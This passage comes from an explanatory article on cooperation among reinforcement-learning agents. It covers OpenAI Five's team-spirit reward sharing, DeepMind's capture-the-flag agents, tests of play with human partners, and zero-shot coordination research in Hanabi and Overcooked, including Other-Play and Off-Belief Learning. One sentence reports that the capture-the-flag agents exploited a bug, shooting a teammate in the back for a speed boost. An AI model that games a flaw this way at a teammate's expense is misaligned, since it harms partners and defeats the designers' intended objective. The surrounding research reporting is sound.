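where τ, the team spirit, lay between 0 and 1. At 0, heroes kept whatever they earned. At 1, all five received the average.

Every hero already got the same amount for a tower or a win, so averaging left those rewards unchanged, and the heroes had some common aims even at τ = 0. Team spirit mattered for individual rewards, such as those for gold and deaths. Suppose a hero can save teammates by dying in their place. Its own death lowers its reward by 1 − 0.8τ, and each life it saves spares it a loss of 0.2τ. Counting only the penalties for dying, the hero is better off sacrificing itself for two teammates if τ is above 0.83, and for three if τ is above 0.71.

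Team spirit also changes when it pays to rely on a teammate. In the engage game with two heroes, one who attacks alone now gets −10 + 6τ, and one who stays out of a teammate's attack gets 2 − 6τ. The payoffs for attacking together and holding back together remain 10 and 2. The reliance threshold becomes

(12 − 6τ) / [(12 − 6τ) + (8 + 6τ)] = 0.6 − 0.3τ.

The threshold falls from 0.6 when heroes keep their own rewards to 0.3 when they share everything. In a team of five, the average also includes three heroes who may be elsewhere. If the attack doesn't affect their rewards, the threshold is (12 − 9.6τ)/(20 − 12τ), which has the same end points but falls more slowly at first.

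Sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to tell how much its own actions contributed. In the earlier example, a hero compared two ways to play a fight while four teammates earned points at random. The hero needed about 200 tries of each option under a fully shared reward, but only one if it received just its own points. The last column of the table gives the number of tries needed for the same precision at other levels of team spirit.

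| Team spirit | Threshold, two heroes | Threshold, team of five | Tries per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 200 |

Going from 0.8 to 1 makes learning take five times as long in this example. A designer might therefore start with little sharing while heroes learn to move and fight, then increase it once they can do both.

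### How much sharing did OpenAI Five need?

OpenAI followed that plan, raising team spirit from 0 to 1 while training its June 2018 version and from 0.3 to 1 in the run that later beat OG. The commentator Blitz, who played against the 2018 version, compared it to "five selfless players". When team spirit (τ) is 1, that phrase almost literally describes the rewards, since a hero loses no more by dying than by letting a teammate die.

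Berner and colleagues tested the early part of the plan in smaller training runs. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A simple hand-written program scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. Below a rating of 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0. Agents trained with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

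OpenAI expected a team spirit of 1, which splits rewards equally among teammates, to work best later in training because it matches the goal of winning as a team. These runs ended far too early to test this, and OpenAI lacked the resources to repeat every experiment to see how much the results varied.

A second full-scale training run gives some evidence about the later stages. OpenAI started it from scratch after the match against OG to check that its final code would reproduce the result. Team spirit stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, until the heroes had a rating of about 210, and then rose to 0.8. It was scheduled to rise eventually to 1, but the new heroes reached OpenAI Five's level before that. They went on to win over 98% of games against its final version, and OpenAI then stopped the run.

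The new heroes therefore didn't need full sharing to beat a team that had beaten the world champions. But the run doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because the new heroes also trained on the final setup throughout, while the original ones spent ten months learning as the rules, inputs and network kept changing.

OpenAI also tried a run that based rewards only on winning or losing. All five heroes always received the same reward, so team spirit had no effect. They learned much more slowly than heroes trained with the full list of rewards, but they reached a rating of 155 and regularly beat the hand-written program. Berner and colleagues thought the heroes played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of a game.

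OpenAI also briefly tried picking the team spirit for each game at random from four values and giving the network that value as an input, hoping to see both very selfless and very selfish games. It decided this wasn't helping and went back to one setting at a time.

### The Divine Rapier

Heroes drop the item Divine Rapier when they die, and any ally or enemy can then pick it up. In the second run, it set off a downward spiral, with rewards and rating falling as heroes began to use it. When OpenAI repeated the training without the item, the rating kept improving.

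The original run had no such trouble, although its heroes could buy the item from November 2018. Berner and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to team spirit, which had already reached 1 in the original run by then. A valuable item that changes hands may make rewards vary more, so that the network can't learn to predict them reliably.

This explanation makes sense when the Rapier passes between teammates. If a dying hero's ally picks it up, the gold and experience it helps to earn go mainly to that ally when team spirit is low, but equally to all five heroes when it is 1. An enemy who picks it up hurts the whole team at any setting. Another possible explanation is that the original heroes were already strong when they first got the item, having won three games against a professional team, Team Lithium, in October. OpenAI compared training with and without the Rapier but reports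 no run that kept the item and changed only the team spirit, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Five copies and what passed between them

OpenAI Five's heroes ran copies of one network, though people sometimes describe them as five independently trained agents. The copies also had nearly identical observations. Only a few of the roughly 16,000 input values depended on which hero a copy controlled, such as the distance to each unit, the terrain nearby and the hero's own last action.

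This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty that independent learners face in the engage game. Training that makes one hero more willing to attack also affects its teammates, because they all run on the same network, so a hero is less likely to attack alone. The copies can still act differently because each has its own memory and controls a different hero.

Early on, OpenAI Five's heroes favoured large group battles over gathering resources, and fell far behind if their opponents avoided these fights. At one stage, all five tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths and fight whoever came along, giving up the resources on the other two. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to paths at random during training and penalizing them for leaving, but a later test showed that this made little difference.

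The heroes in OpenAI's final Dota 2 system could share some information, contrary to a common belief. OpenAI did report that they had no explicit communication channel, but that described the system as of June 6, 2018. In the final version, each copy first turned its observations into a long list of numbers. For each position in the first quarter of that list, all five copies then received the highest value any of them had. Berner and colleagues added this step so that each copy could respond to the few inputs that differed between heroes.

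The pooling step counts as communication under the strict definition of decentralised execution, which requires each agent to act only on its own observations. The communication was narrow because the step came before the part of the network that held each hero's memory and chose its actions. A hero could learn what a teammate had just done but not what it was about to do. Berner and colleagues did not test how well the heroes played without the inputs that differed between heroes, and they say the heroes may not have needed them.

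Heroes could work out most of this even without pooling. Changes in a teammate's position, mana and cooldowns already showed what it had just done, so agents didn't need the separate report that Irpan had expected. The full list of inputs, published later, confirms that each copy received all three. Irpan found it less surprising that the heroes learned to cooperate when they had so much information.

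A copy also had an unusually good basis for predicting its teammates because they followed the same policy and saw nearly the same things. It lacked only their memories and the outcomes of their random choices. A human player or an agent from another training run would not have this advantage.

### Thirty learners with changing teammates

DeepMind's agents could not rely on having copies of themselves as partners. In capture the flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents, and a tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

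In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents at once, each with its own network. The agents played two against two on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, so unlike a Dota 2 hero, it often could not tell where its teammate was.

For every training game, the system chose one agent at random and then three others, mostly of similar skill. An agent that the first would beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be chosen as one of equal skill. The system then split the four into teams at random, so a partner in one game could be an opponent in the next. An agent that learned to work with only one partner would have done badly in most of its games.

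Each agent also learned from its own rewards. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it, and each agent had its own weight for each kind, initially set at random. During training, weaker agents periodically became copies of better ones, and each reward weight or learning setting they copied had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. Weights that helped agents win therefore spread through the population.

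This process could adjust how much an agent valued its teammate's success, much as OpenAI adjusted team spirit by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 weights changed. The reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. None of the three concerns a teammate, so the paper doesn't show how selfless the agents became.

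The copying also made the 30 agents less independent than agents from 30 separate training runs, because some had recently been copied from others. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation of their method.

The closest measure of cooperation was a variant called fetch, in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can on an unfamiliar map with no opponents. The table gives the average number of flags per match for agents that had trained on the ordinary game.

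| How the agents trained | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| With copies of themselves, standard game points as rewards | 9 |
| In a population, standard game points as rewards | 14 |
| In a population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| As above, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

The last row describes the full system, which DeepMind called FTW, short for "For The Win". One part of its network updates at every step and another updates more slowly, which helps an agent remember and carry out longer plans. Quake III's built-in scripted opponents collected 14 flags.

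Every addition helped, but fetch doesn't distinguish better teamwork from better navigation. A pair that remembers the route to each base will collect more flags even if neither agent pays attention to the other. The gain from 9 to 14 doesn't isolate the effect of varied teammates either, because agents in the population also copied better agents and inherited their learning settings.

Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around, but later they almost stopped. Defending the home base became more common towards the end of training. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, attribute the drop in following to agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, because two agents that go everywhere together can't attack and defend at once.

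According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agents also exploited a bug in which shooting a teammate in the back gave a speed boost.

### Games with and against people

DeepMind invited 40 people with first-person game experience to a tournament that mixed people and agents at random, both as teammates and as opponents. Nobody told the participants which players were agents, and they could not communicate with each other. Pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than pairs of FTW agents. People beat two FTW agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed pairs won about 5% of the time.

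Jaderberg and colleagues take these wins as evidence that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence is weak because the agents were much stronger players than people. Replacing one of two people with an agent should improve a team even if the agent ignores its partner.

The agents' aim explains part of their success. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for people, and reacted faster. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often against scripted opponents but still did better than people. DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

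Two professional game testers, who had more time to find a weakness and could talk to each other freely, learned to beat the agents consistently on one complex map after six hours. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, then coordinated their own captures to avoid them. This strategy depended on a fixed map. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time and drew another 6%.

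DeepMind also asked the tournament's participants about their teammates. In the 2019 account, Jaderberg and colleagues report in a single sentence that people rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but they give neither the scores nor the wording of the questions. The 2018 paper doesn't mention a survey. Participants didn't know who was an agent, so prejudice for or against machines is unlikely to explain the result. The agents' skill might explain it, since a teammate who keeps bringing back flags is pleasant to play with, and people may have called that collaboration.

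Some researchers doubted that the agents were collaborating. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, argued that they merely responded to the game and did not exchange messages as human players do, according to *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too*, Lifeboat Foundation's repost of a New York Times article. But the people in DeepMind's tournament couldn't exchange messages either, and they could still play as a team. An agent can rely on a teammate without exchanging messages, as a hero does when it attacks in the engage game.

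### Did the agents rely on each other?

Jaderberg declined to define teamwork when journalists asked, but gave an example of agents relying on each other. According to Futurism, Jaderberg said an agent can wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear only if it is relying on its teammates. While the agent waits, its own flag is undefended unless its teammate protects it, and the team can't score unless that flag is at home.

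The rules allow a simpler explanation, however. The enemy flag returns to its base when a teammate captures it, but also when the teammate is tagged on the way home and an opponent touches the dropped flag. An agent waiting in the enemy base can therefore get another chance at the flag even if its teammate fails. One could distinguish the two explanations by giving the agent a teammate that never defends and checking whether the agent stops waiting. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 account reports such a test.

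DeepMind trained simple classifiers to read facts about the game from an agent's internal state, and found one artificial neuron that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. The agents therefore kept track of at least some of what their teammates were doing. An agent must keep track of a teammate to rely on it selectively, but the classifiers did not measure whether an agent took more risks when it had a dependable partner.

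The skill ratings could not reveal this either. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated a team's rating by adding up its members' ratings:

P(blue team wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400)),

where B and R are the totals for the blue and red teams. A pair with ratings of 1,600 and 1,400 would have an even chance against two agents rated 1,500, however well or badly the members of each pair fitted together. If two agents won more often as partners than their separate ratings predicted, the formula would simply give both of them higher ratings.

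OpenAI came somewhat closer by training small additional networks to predict from a hero's internal state whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the networks sometimes predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five then did. In a few other cases, the predictions were low for one or two heroes, and the replay showed them busy elsewhere. When the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden approached a tower, the predictions for them rose, then fell to zero as opponents chased them away.

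These predictions suggest that the heroes' plans often agreed, but each hero predicted only what it would do itself. The crucial number in the engage game is p, the chance that the teammate will attack, and OpenAI did not have its heroes predict that. The training also gave less weight to attacks further in the future, so even a hero's prediction about itself wasn't a true probability.

Berner and colleagues observed that OpenAI Five used powerful abilities with long cooldowns more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This difference is similarly hard to interpret. Using them readily would be sensible for a hero whose teammates nearly always follow up, but it could also mean that the heroes placed too little value on the next fight, or that people wait too long.

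OpenAI Five's training did little to reward learning when to rely on a teammate. In one training game in five, the opponents ran an older version of the network, but a hero's teammates always ran the current one. A hero that assumed its teammates would follow could therefore do as well in training as one that checked whether they would.

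## Why do agents that win with their training partners fail with strangers?

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, in which an agent plays with and against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play rewards whatever works among the copies, including conventions that agents from other training runs don't share.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

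Suppose two agents score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Matching on any of the first nine scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine and keep pulling it. A second training run is just as likely to settle on any of the nine, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but agents trained to maximise their own team's score never choose it.

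If all ten levers paid 1, two strangers could average only 0.1. Cutting the pay of one lever to 0.9 raises the best average they can achieve to 0.9, because both can single out that lever. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that nothing distinguishes the other nine levers unless the players share labels for them, such as numbers painted on the handles.

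The distinctive lever is a good choice only if the stranger is likely enough to pull it too. If the stranger pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine top levers at random, the distinctive lever is worth 0.9p on average and each top lever is worth (1 − p)/9. The distinctive lever is therefore the better choice when p is above about 0.11, the reliance threshold. With a partner from ordinary self-play, p is 0, so an agent that pulled the distinctive lever would score 0. To score 0.9, both players need training that prepares them for strangers, such as Hu and colleagues' Other-Play algorithm.

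### Private codes

Agents can also develop private codes for exchanging information. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the pet. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game early, which gains the pair 1 point.

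In self-play, Alice and Bob learn that "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or the reverse, and earn 10. Showing the pet would earn only 7. If their codes match with probability p, the signal is worth 20p − 10 on average, the same as attacking in the engage game, so it beats showing the pet only when p is above 0.85. Partners who trained together have settled on a code, so their p is 1, but p is about 0.5 for agents from separate runs. With a stranger, the signal is therefore worth about 0 on average, and Alice should show the pet instead.

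Larger codes are even less likely to match. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 ways to pair the numbers with the letters, and two codes chosen at random agree on one number in four on average. A correct guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Over 16 rounds, training partners can earn 16 points, while a Bob who applies its own code to a stranger's letters averages −8. Bob learns the true number after every round and could use it to work out the stranger's code, but a pair with a settled code never needs to do this in training.

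### How to measure play with strangers

Researchers usually measure the problem by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's starting weights and chance events. They then pair agents from different runs. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average return when one policy plays the first role and another plays the second. If run A produces the policies π_A¹ and π_A², its self-play score is

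SP(A) = J(π_A¹, π_A²),

and its cross-play score with run B is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)].

The second formula tries both ways of mixing the two runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average these scores over S runs:

average SP = (1/S) Σ SP(i)

average XP = [1 / (S(S − 1))] Σ XP(i, j), over all i ≠ j.

Self-play training raises only the first of these averages. The difference between them is the self-play–cross-play gap.

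Suppose four runs of the cat-and-dog game produce two codes, one in runs A and B and the opposite one in runs C and D. The cross-play table looks like this:

| | Bob from A | Bob from B | Bob from C | Bob from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice from A** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Alice from B** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Alice from C** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Alice from D** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

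The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the self-play scores, which are all perfect. The other twelve cells average −3.3, even though each agent plays perfectly with one of the three other runs, which appears in the table as blocks of high scores. An agent whose code nobody else shares has a high score on the diagonal and low scores in the rest of its row and column, while an agent that plays badly has a low score on the diagonal too.

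One poor partner can distort the average cross-play score because it appears in many cells. Hu and colleagues tested groups of 12 agents in the card game Hanabi, so each agent appeared in 22 of the 132 cross-play cells. In one group, leaving out the worst agent raised the average from 17.65 to 21.09 out of 25. Cells that share an agent are also not independent, so Wolski and colleagues use each run in only one pairing when they estimate the margin of error.

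### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together, and each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to stack each colour in order, starting with 1, and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25.

On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or number and points out all of a teammate's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
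- **Discard a card.** The team gets a token back.
- **Play a card.** If it isn't the next card in its stack, the team loses one of three lives. Losing all three ends the game, with a score of 0 under the published rules.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of every card they need, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate points out a single red card, for example, its holder may infer that it is safe to play, since the teammate would have little other reason to mention it. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners make such inferences in their first game.

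Learning agents also give hints extra meanings, which can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues recorded how agents responded to each hint over 1,000 games. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card, which can lose the team a life. Bard and colleagues found similar differences: one agent used colour hints to mark the fourth card as safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

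The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be very large. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with SAD, which was one of the strongest learning methods for the game at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. They had four different network designs, so they differed in more than their random seeds.

Forkel and colleagues measured the gap for independent PPO with two to five players. They also varied the entropy bonus, an extra reward during training for keeping choices random. The table shows scores with a small and a larger bonus.

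| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two kinds of agent scored almost the same in two-player self-play, 24.51 and 24.48, but one scored nine points more than the other with strangers. With the small bonus, cross-play was far worse in larger teams. One likely reason is that every player came from a different run, so a four-player team had six pairs of players who could misunderstand each other, while a two-player team had one.

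Separate runs sometimes learn similar codes. Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents, which learn values for actions and remember only the last action, used nearly the same strategy in every run. They mostly gave number hints, typically to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that having so little memory left the agents with fewer possible strategies. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Forkel and colleagues' PPO agents needed a much larger entropy bonus to work with strangers when they had no memory than when they had it. This may be because an agent that sees only the latest observation has to pack more meaning into each hint.

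### Three causes of failure

Agents can score poorly in cross-play because their conventions conflict, because they face situations they never met in training, or because they simply play badly. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these three causes.

Gessler and colleagues' Button Game resembles the cat-and-dog game, but the players don't need to agree on a code. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button can light either an odd-numbered bulb or an even-numbered one, depending on the pet. Bob can always guess the pet correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice usually lit. A Bob that had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

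Wider experience solves the Button Game because the bulb always identifies the pet. It can't solve the cat-and-dog game the same way, because a Bob that has met both codes still can't tell from a single "on" signal which code a new Alice is using.

Gessler and colleagues applied the same idea to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks move around a kitchen, preparing and delivering dishes for points. They trained ten agents separately, then repeatedly paired them and saved every tenth state from these mixed games. The saved states became starting points for further self-play, so each agent practised in situations that strangers had created but never trained with a stranger. This should shrink the gap if unfamiliar situations caused it, but leave much of it if conflicting conventions did.

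They then repeated the test in OvercookedV2, a version in which some information, such as the current recipe, may be visible to only one cook. The table shows results from three of the original kitchens, followed by four of the new ones.

| Kitchen | Self-play, usual starts | Cross-play, usual starts | Self-play, saved starts | Cross-play, saved starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
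| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Demo Cook Simple (V2) | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple (V2) | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring (V2) | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time Simple (V2) | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the gap in the original game. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71. Self-play scores there also rose by 55 points, so some of the improvement with strangers probably came from better play in general. Starting every run from the same pool of states may also have led the agents towards similar habits, even though they never trained together.

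Recordings of the games showed that most of the gap in the new kitchens remained because self-play agents used private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a stranger, these agents often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

Lack of skill is the easiest cause to check, because it also lowers self-play scores. When Bard and colleagues used one method to train agents for two-player Hanabi in separate runs, about a third of the runs scored below 15 with their own partners and had apparently stopped improving. Researchers can exclude such runs before measuring cross-play, as Bard and colleagues did by pairing only the ten best.

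However, more skill can make an agent's private conventions worse for strangers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play OvercookedV2. When told to maximise self-play, more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When told to write programs that work well with independently written partners, more capable models did better in cross-play. The models, tools and time limit were the same in both cases, so the goal made the difference. The result also shows that private conventions can arise in programs written by language models, as well as in neural networks trained by trial and error.

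### When an unfamiliar teammate did no harm

In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (December 2025), LeRoy and Kolb found no drop in performance with a new teammate. They trained teams of two drones and two observers to catch moving targets. With independent PPO, each agent had its own network and always trained with the same three learning partners. They compared this with rotating training, in which every agent had three policies that learned by different algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) and used a random one in each episode. They also tried a shared version of PPO, with one network for both drones and another for both observers.

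The test with an unfamiliar teammate replaced one policy in each episode with one trained by another algorithm, DDQN. The table shows average rewards and standard deviations.

| Training | Usual teammates | One unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating partners | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| Shared PPO | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO generalised about as well as rotating training, which took three times as many training steps. They suggest that independent learning prevents private habits because teammates keep changing their behaviour as they learn. But teammates' behaviour also changes during training in Hanabi, where independent PPO with a small entropy bonus scored only 0.31 with strangers in four-player games.

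The task itself is a better explanation. Drones and observers have different abilities, so the agents don't have to negotiate who does what. When an observer spots a target, the game automatically shows it to nearby drones, so the observer doesn't need a signaling code to report it. Each role also has its own rewards. A drone that sees a target can chase it without knowing how its teammates learned to play. The test also included only one unfamiliar policy at a time.

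The comparison between the two training methods is also uncertain. Rotating training scored 45 points higher with the new teammate, but LeRoy and Kolb call the difference insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. Those deviations measure how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty in an average also depends on the number of episodes. About 110 test episodes per method would be enough to make a 45-point difference twice its standard error. However, DDQN is closely related to the DQN policies in the rotating pool, which may have given rotating training an advantage.

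Shared PPO's agents scored below zero even with their usual teammates, so lack of skill is enough to explain their poor score with the new one. LeRoy and Kolb suspect that the mirrored agents developed habits that worked only with each other, but the score is weak evidence about such conventions.

### Is changing the random seed enough?

Cross-play between seeds is a convenient test, but real strangers would differ in more than their seeds. Treutlein and colleagues argue that designers of agents meant to work with strangers should be able to agree only on high-level ideas, not on code, settings or seeds. Two teams that follow the same published description could still write quite different programs, and small details of a program can affect how well PPO learns.

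In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether such details matter. They used Other-Play, with independent PPO as the underlying algorithm, to train agents to play the cooperative card game Yokai. They created 22 implementations by varying eight details, including the discount factor, the number of hidden layers and how the networks' weights were initialised. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, for a total of 176 runs.

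Wolski and colleagues discarded half of the implementations because their self-play scores were below 5. Among the other 11, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The researchers conclude that pairing agents from different seeds was a reasonable substitute for pairing agents from different implementations.

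Changing the implementation added no further misunderstanding, but this doesn't mean that the agents worked well with strangers. The result also covers only one game, one base algorithm and one training method, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. The variants all came from one research group, which might interpret a description more consistently than several groups would. The eight details did not include the entropy bonus, which made a large difference in Hanabi, although Wolski and colleagues had tried two values of it in an earlier step.

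In Hanabi, network design affected cross-play even between agents trained with Other-Play. Hu and colleagues' agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across seeds, but those with more complex networks developed different strategies from one another and did worse.

Even an average over several seeds can be misleading. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every run plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of those three.

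Agents can also pass the seed test but fail with partners from a different source. Chirra and colleagues paired independent PPO agents with two kinds of bot in two-player Hanabi. One kind had learned from records of human games, and the other, Will-Hanabi, followed conventions that human players use. The "high" row in the table is for agents trained with a larger entropy bonus.

| Entropy bonus | Self-play | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
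|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |

The larger bonus raised the score with agents trained from other seeds by almost nine points but did not clearly improve it with either kind of bot. Agents from separate runs had learned to work together, but the conventions they shared were still not the ones people use.

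## Can agents be trained to cooperate with partners they have never met?

Separate training runs often settle the same arbitrary choice differently. A designer can't know in advance which choices a stranger's agent learned, but can change their own agent's training so that it no longer rewards arbitrary choices. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without joint training. Independent designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

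### Shuffling the labels

In Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues used to solve the lever game, an agent trains with copies of itself that use shuffled labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the average return of the two policies together. Other-Play maximises

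E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the renaming.

In the game where Alice sees a cat or a dog, swapping "on" and "off" is a symmetry. If Alice turns the light on for a cat and these labels are randomly swapped for Bob, he guesses correctly half the time, so her average reward is 0. Showing Bob the pet gives a reward of 7 with either labeling, so Alice learns to do that.

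Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering its five colours. At the start of each training game, every agent draws its own reordering, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. A pair therefore can't learn that a red hint means "discard your first card". The table shows the effect on SAD, the learning method whose agents had scored badly with strangers. Some agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were safe to play or discard.

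| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that predicting cards encourages agents to act on facts about the cards, which all runs have in common.

The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played once with an Other-Play agent and once with a leading self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points a team had when it lost its last life. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The two agents came from different training set-ups, so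 Other-Play may not explain the whole difference.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and reordering the colours does not prevent this. Treutlein and colleagues give a smaller example with two rounds of lever-pulling. Players who match by luck in the first round will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Both rules score equally under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will always fail to match a partner who switches.

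Someone must also supply the list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, say that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each learning to play with the agent one level below it. Hu and colleagues tried this in 2020 but did not reach high cross-play scores. Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once.

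The larger entropy bonus that helped separately trained Hanabi agents doesn't require a list of symmetries either. But Chirra and colleagues note that in some games, a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary choices leads to poor returns.

### Taking actions at face value

Hanabi players often read more into a hint than the fact it states. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to use only that fact.

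They start from a reference policy π₀, usually random play. The new policy π₁ then learns under two assumptions: all past actions came from π₀, and everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of a position to agent i is

V(hᵢ) = Σ P(h | hᵢ, π₀) V^π₁(h),

where hᵢ is what the agent has observed and done, and the sum covers every full history h of the game that fits it. A random player would turn the light on equally often for a cat and a dog. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, values a guess at 0 and ends the game for 1 point. Alice expects this and shows Bob the pet, for 7.

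The split between past and future is essential. If Alice just learned the best reply to a random partner, she would expect Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet, so she would end the game at once for 1 point.

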